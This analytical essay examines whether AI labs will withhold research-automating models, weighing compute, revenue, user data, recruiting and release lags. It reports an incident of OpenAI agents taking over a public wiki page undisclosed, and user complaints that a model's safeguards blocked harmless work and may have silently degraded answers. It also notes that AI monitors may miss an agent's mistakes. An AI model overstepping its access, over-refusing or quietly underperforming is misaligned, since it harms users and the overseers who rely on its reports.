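| Releasing it would help competitors | 12 |
| Serving customers would use scarce compute | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 |
| **For releasing it** | |
| The lab needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Governments might prevent secrecy | 7 |
| The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
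| Outside specialists can find valuable uses | 4 |
| Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

One person could give reasons on both sides, so these numbers don't show how many people favored each side. Still, user data, failure reports and recruiting were not among the common reasons for release. A start-up founder thought that researchers overestimate the chance of secrecy because they think mainly about superintelligence, while the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". On the other side, a former researcher at a frontier lab suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would make it very expensive to give that compute to customers.

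The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) took part. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations. Only seven worked at frontier labs at the time, and four more had done so before. Field alone identified the reasons in the transcripts, and Claude sorted people by their overall position. Even if the 20 clear answers had come from a random sample, ten out of 20 would be consistent with about 27% to 73% of researchers expecting secrecy. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use, but this seems to be a looser prediction.

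Events since then fit the mixed answers better. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sold models that speed up AI research, but employees at both companies say that much stronger models remain unreleased, which is closer to what half of the 20 expected.

### User data and work that a program can check

Agents need the least human help with research when a program can check the result. For example, an agent can change a training method, train a small model with it, measure how well that model predicts text it hasn't seen, and try something else. The lab can get as much of this feedback as its processors allow, without involving customers. Agents may also learn to build the simulated environments that labs now pay others to build, which would make one of the main substitutes for user data much cheaper.

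Research agents also produce usage data. When a researcher asks an agent to repair a broken training run, the lab can record the request, the agent's attempts and whether the repair worked. Each record is an example of the work the lab wants its next model to do. If a thousand researchers each delegated ten tasks a day, the lab would collect 2.5 million records over 250 working days. If the outcome was clear in only one in ten, the lab would still have 250,000 useful examples, five times as many as in Tencent's main training set for its code assistant.

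User data may become more valuable for skills that no program can check, such as explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient or writing a speech that suits the speaker. If every lab can cheaply train its models to write correct code, these other skills will do more to distinguish products. Users' reactions are noisy evidence of these skills, but better than a unit test. In five of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers mentioned the quality or quantity of data as a possible limit on AI research. One of them, at a frontier lab, thought data determined how far self-improvement could go.

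This is a good reason to expect user data to remain valuable for consumer products, but it applies much less to automated research. Research agents most lack judgement about which experiments are worth running. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones.

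A lab's own researchers accept or reject agents' research proposals every day, and those decisions can teach a model to recognise good ones. Public users' questions about recipes and tax returns can't teach this, even if a hundred million people ask them. Internal deployment is therefore a better source of data than public release for the skill that would speed up research the most.

Experts can also judge an unreleased model's work if the lab publishes it. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Finding such errors takes skilled people unless a computer has checked the proof. Labs will need more of that skill as agents produce more candidate discoveries,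 but they can get it from a few hundred specialists without launching a product.

### Failures in research agents

Automation also changes which failures a lab most needs to know about. Bad mortgage advice from a chatbot may harm only the person who receives it, whereas a research agent's mistake may affect later models. If the agent breaks an evaluation without anyone noticing, the lab may misjudge a training method and use it in the next model, which may then do research itself.

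Customers are unlikely to find such faults, because their agents don't have access to a lab's training systems. Using agents more heavily inside the lab should reveal more of these faults. For a lab that cares mainly about research, automation therefore makes ordinary customers' failure reports less important than its own monitoring.

However, people inside the lab can inspect a smaller share of the work as agents do more of it. At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, someone who read agents' logs for an hour a day would have to cover about 46 hours of agent work in that hour. AI monitors can read much more, but a monitor that resembles the agent may miss the same mistakes. A researcher at a non-profit told Field and colleagues that internal-only deployment was a big risk factor because there would be less information. A lab with few human reviewers may therefore gain more from outside scrutiny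 than it did when people wrote most of the code.

Outsiders have already exposed one such problem without using the model that caused it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company hadn't disclosed it. Outsiders could see the effects because the page was public, but they couldn't have seen the same behaviour in a private code repository.

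*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, proposes giving safety researchers and auditors the same models as a lab's staff, mainly so that they can do more work. They could also report failures, and several described problems with Fable 5 in the comments. A strategy researcher said its safeguards often blocked harmless work. Someone studying unusual model designs stopped using it after some refusals, partly because they feared it would silently give worse answers to the requests it accepted. A trial with a few dozen outside researchers could have revealed both problems. For research agents, a lab can probably get the most useful failure reports from a limited release to experts.

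### Fewer recruits, or better ones

The limited evidence on recruiting suggests that a large lab's products help it hire mainly by paying for salaries and processors. Agents could reduce even this benefit by doing work the lab would otherwise hire people to do. When OpenAI asked 101 people how they would trade colleagues for AI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that these researchers already consider agents a substitute for a good deal of human labour.

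Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels. If agents can answer such questions, the lab needs fewer engineers to do so.

The best researchers may still become more valuable, because each one can direct more agents. A researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day, October's median, uses about $600,000 in 250 working days at customers' prices. If better judgement made those agents 20% more productive, it would add $120,000 a year to the value of the researcher's own work. For someone using $23,000 a day, it would add over $1 million. A lab might reasonably pay more for that judgement as its agents improve, until the agents develop good judgement too. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people's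 advantage in ideas would last.

A public launch advertises a lab to thousands of competent engineers, whom agents may increasingly replace. It is a poor way to find a few exceptional researchers, because the people with the best research judgement already know which labs are ahead. The recruiting benefit of selling models to the public should therefore shrink as automation advances.

### Capital becomes more useful

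Automation makes money more valuable to a lab because the lab can turn it into research labour faster. Finding and training a good researcher takes months. Once a lab has a capable agent and spare processors, it can start another thousand copies of the agent the same day. If a release brings in more capital, the lab can therefore pay for more research labour as well as more experiments.

But automation also makes the processors that serve customers more valuable for research. When agents were weak, a lab with idle processors still needed people to think of experiments and write the code. With strong agents, the lab can use those processors to run agents that do this work. Automation therefore increases the main financial benefit of release, but also its main drawback, which is that serving customers takes processors away from research.

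Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. At that rate, revenue doubles every four months, so a lab whose sales stayed flat for four months because it withheld a model would have half the revenue of one that kept growing. Todd argues that higher revenue pays for more compute, which keeps the cycle going.

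This growth comes from a series of better models, so a lab can't assume the growth will continue with its old product. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* was very surprised by the idea that companies could keep growing exponentially without releasing better models. Another replied that a lab could keep its largest model private while making smaller ones cheaper and better through distillation and further training. The post's author thought sales might also keep growing because many customers have yet to adopt existing models. Both replies are plausible for a year or so, but become less convincing if a rival sells its best model.

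A lab could also raise capital without new sales. The commenters suggested private demonstrations and government funding, and one proposed that labs could show the world their progress using METR's forecasts of how fast the labs' research is accelerating. An outside estimate is more credible than a lab's own, but because of Anthropic's redactions, investors have to take much of METR's estimate on trust. An investor convinced that a lab would soon automate AI research might wait longer for revenue, but others would probably still insist on it.

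Of these benefits, capital therefore gains the most value from automation. The lab needs strong products to earn it, but may not need to sell its best model, especially if its competitors are also withholding theirs.

### When release pays for itself

A simple model shows how large these benefits would have to be. Suppose that research speed depends on research compute *C* raised to a power α:

$$\text{research speed} \propto C^{\alpha}.$$

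If α is 1, doubling research compute doubles the speed of research. If α is 0.5, doubling it raises the speed by only 41%. Now suppose that a lab gives a share *s* of its compute to customers, and that data, failure reports and recruits make its research faster by a proportion *b*. The lab breaks even when

$$(1+b)(1-s)^{\alpha}=1, \quad\text{so}\quad b=(1-s)^{-\alpha}-1.$$

With 40% of compute going to customers, the results are:

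| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed compared with keeping all the compute | 77% | 60% |
| Increase needed from data, failure reports and recruits | 29% | 67% |
| The same, if total compute also grows by 30% | 13% | 28% |
| Growth in total compute that would be enough by itself | 67% | 67% |

Automation tends to push α towards 1. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, α is 0.45 when people do the labour, because losing processors reduces only the compute term. When agents running on the same processors do all the labour, losing processors reduces both terms, so α is the sum of their exponents, 0.45 and 0.55, which is 1.

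An increase of 67% from feedback, user data and better recruiting is hard to believe, because it would nearly match the estimated gain from all the AI that Anthropic uses in its research. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had become 90% faster, with about 80% of that due to AI assistance, which amounts to a gain of about 72%. Even an increase of 29% would require far better evidence than small improvements in how many suggestions users accept.

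More compute is a much more plausible way to break even. Suppose the lab starts with 100 processors, all doing research. If 40% of its processors must always serve customers, it needs 167 in total to keep 100 for research. Total compute therefore has to grow by two thirds, whatever α is, because research keeps the same number of processors. If customers always used 40 processors instead, total compute would only have to grow by 40%.

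In either case, customers only have to cover the cost of the processors they use, and Anthropic's customers paid more than five times that cost in the first half of 2026. At that rate, selling models easily pays for itself, even if the lab learns nothing from its users. The remaining revenue also has to cover salaries and other costs, but much of it can go to research.

### How revenue can arrive too late

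The calculation assumes that the lab can turn revenue into processors immediately, but it may have to wait if chips or electricity are scarce. Suppose α is 1 and the lab spends a year with 60 processors for research instead of 100, losing 40% of a year's progress. Revenue from the release then doubles its total to 200 processors, of which 120 do research. Research now goes 20% faster than it would have without the release, so the lab needs another two years to catch up. A lab that made this choice in December 2026 would catch up at the end of 2029, long after March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. With α at 0.5, catching up would take a few months longer because the extra compute speeds up research less.

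The model also treats α as constant, although the first extra processors may help more than later ones. It measures only the lab's own speed, so a release that also helps rivals would need a larger benefit to preserve the lab's lead. Finally, it assumes that processors not serving customers would do useful research, which OpenAI's experience supports. When OpenAI restricted experiments with Astra in August, the compute allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers replaced about 85% of the reduction with work on other models.

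The 40% example compares a lab that serves customers with one that serves none. An established lab already serves customers, so one more release changes less. If a launch raises customers' share of compute from 30% to 35%, the other benefits would have to make research about 4% faster to offset the lost research compute when α is 0.5, or about 8% faster when α is 1. An 8% increase in total compute would also offset the loss.

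A useful new failure report or an exceptional recruit could provide a gain of a few per cent. Extra revenue is less certain. If the new model needs more processors per customer and mostly replaces sales of the old one at the same price, it could add little revenue for the extra compute it uses, unless it keeps customers from leaving for a rival.

### The same delay in a faster race

A lab can try to combine the advantages of release and exclusive use by selling each model a few months late. How much exclusivity this provides depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every *d* months and the release lag is *L* months, the lab's best model is ahead of its newest public one by a factor of

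$$2^{L/d}.$$

A four-month lag produces a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month. To keep the factor at 2 in the second case, the lab would have to cut its lag to one month.

A model's time horizon, a common measure of capability, is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on an update to METR's estimates in 2026, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. At the faster rate, a four-month lag gives the lab's staff a model with a time horizon 2.2 times as long as that of the public's model, compared with 1.4 times at the earlier rate. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning came to use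 a larger share of training compute, so it isn't a forecast of monthly doubling.

A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as useful. *Model access for third-parties* therefore looks at uplift, or how many times faster a model makes software research. It uses projections from the AI Futures model, a forecasting tool:

| Date | Uplift from the best internal model | From a model 3 months older | From a model 6 months older |
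|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In a scenario where AI research accelerates dramatically, a lab's staff in June 2028 would work about 1.4 times as fast as people with models three months older. By the following May, they would work 20 times as fast, with the same three-month lag. The post's author expects these numbers to overstate the gap, because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less. But whatever the exact figures, if progress keeps accelerating, a delay that now gives a lab a modest advantage will give it a larger one.

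That advantage could also compound. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to new models and large budgets for running them could help a lab develop the next model sooner. No controlled comparison shows how strong this effect is. Competition limits the advantage. If a rival releases an equally good model a month later, the lab has only a month's lead over the public, however long it keeps its own model private.

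Faster progress makes late feedback less useful too. If capability doubles every month, users who get a model after four months will be reporting on one a sixteenth as capable as the lab's best. Their complaints about tone may still be relevant, but many others will concern mistakes that newer models no longer make. The lab could learn more by releasing sooner, but safety checks take time. At one doubling a month, capability would have grown elevenfold in the 105 days between first staff use of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. Even the 30 days that the US government may spend with a new model under the voluntary scheme would put the public another doubling behind.
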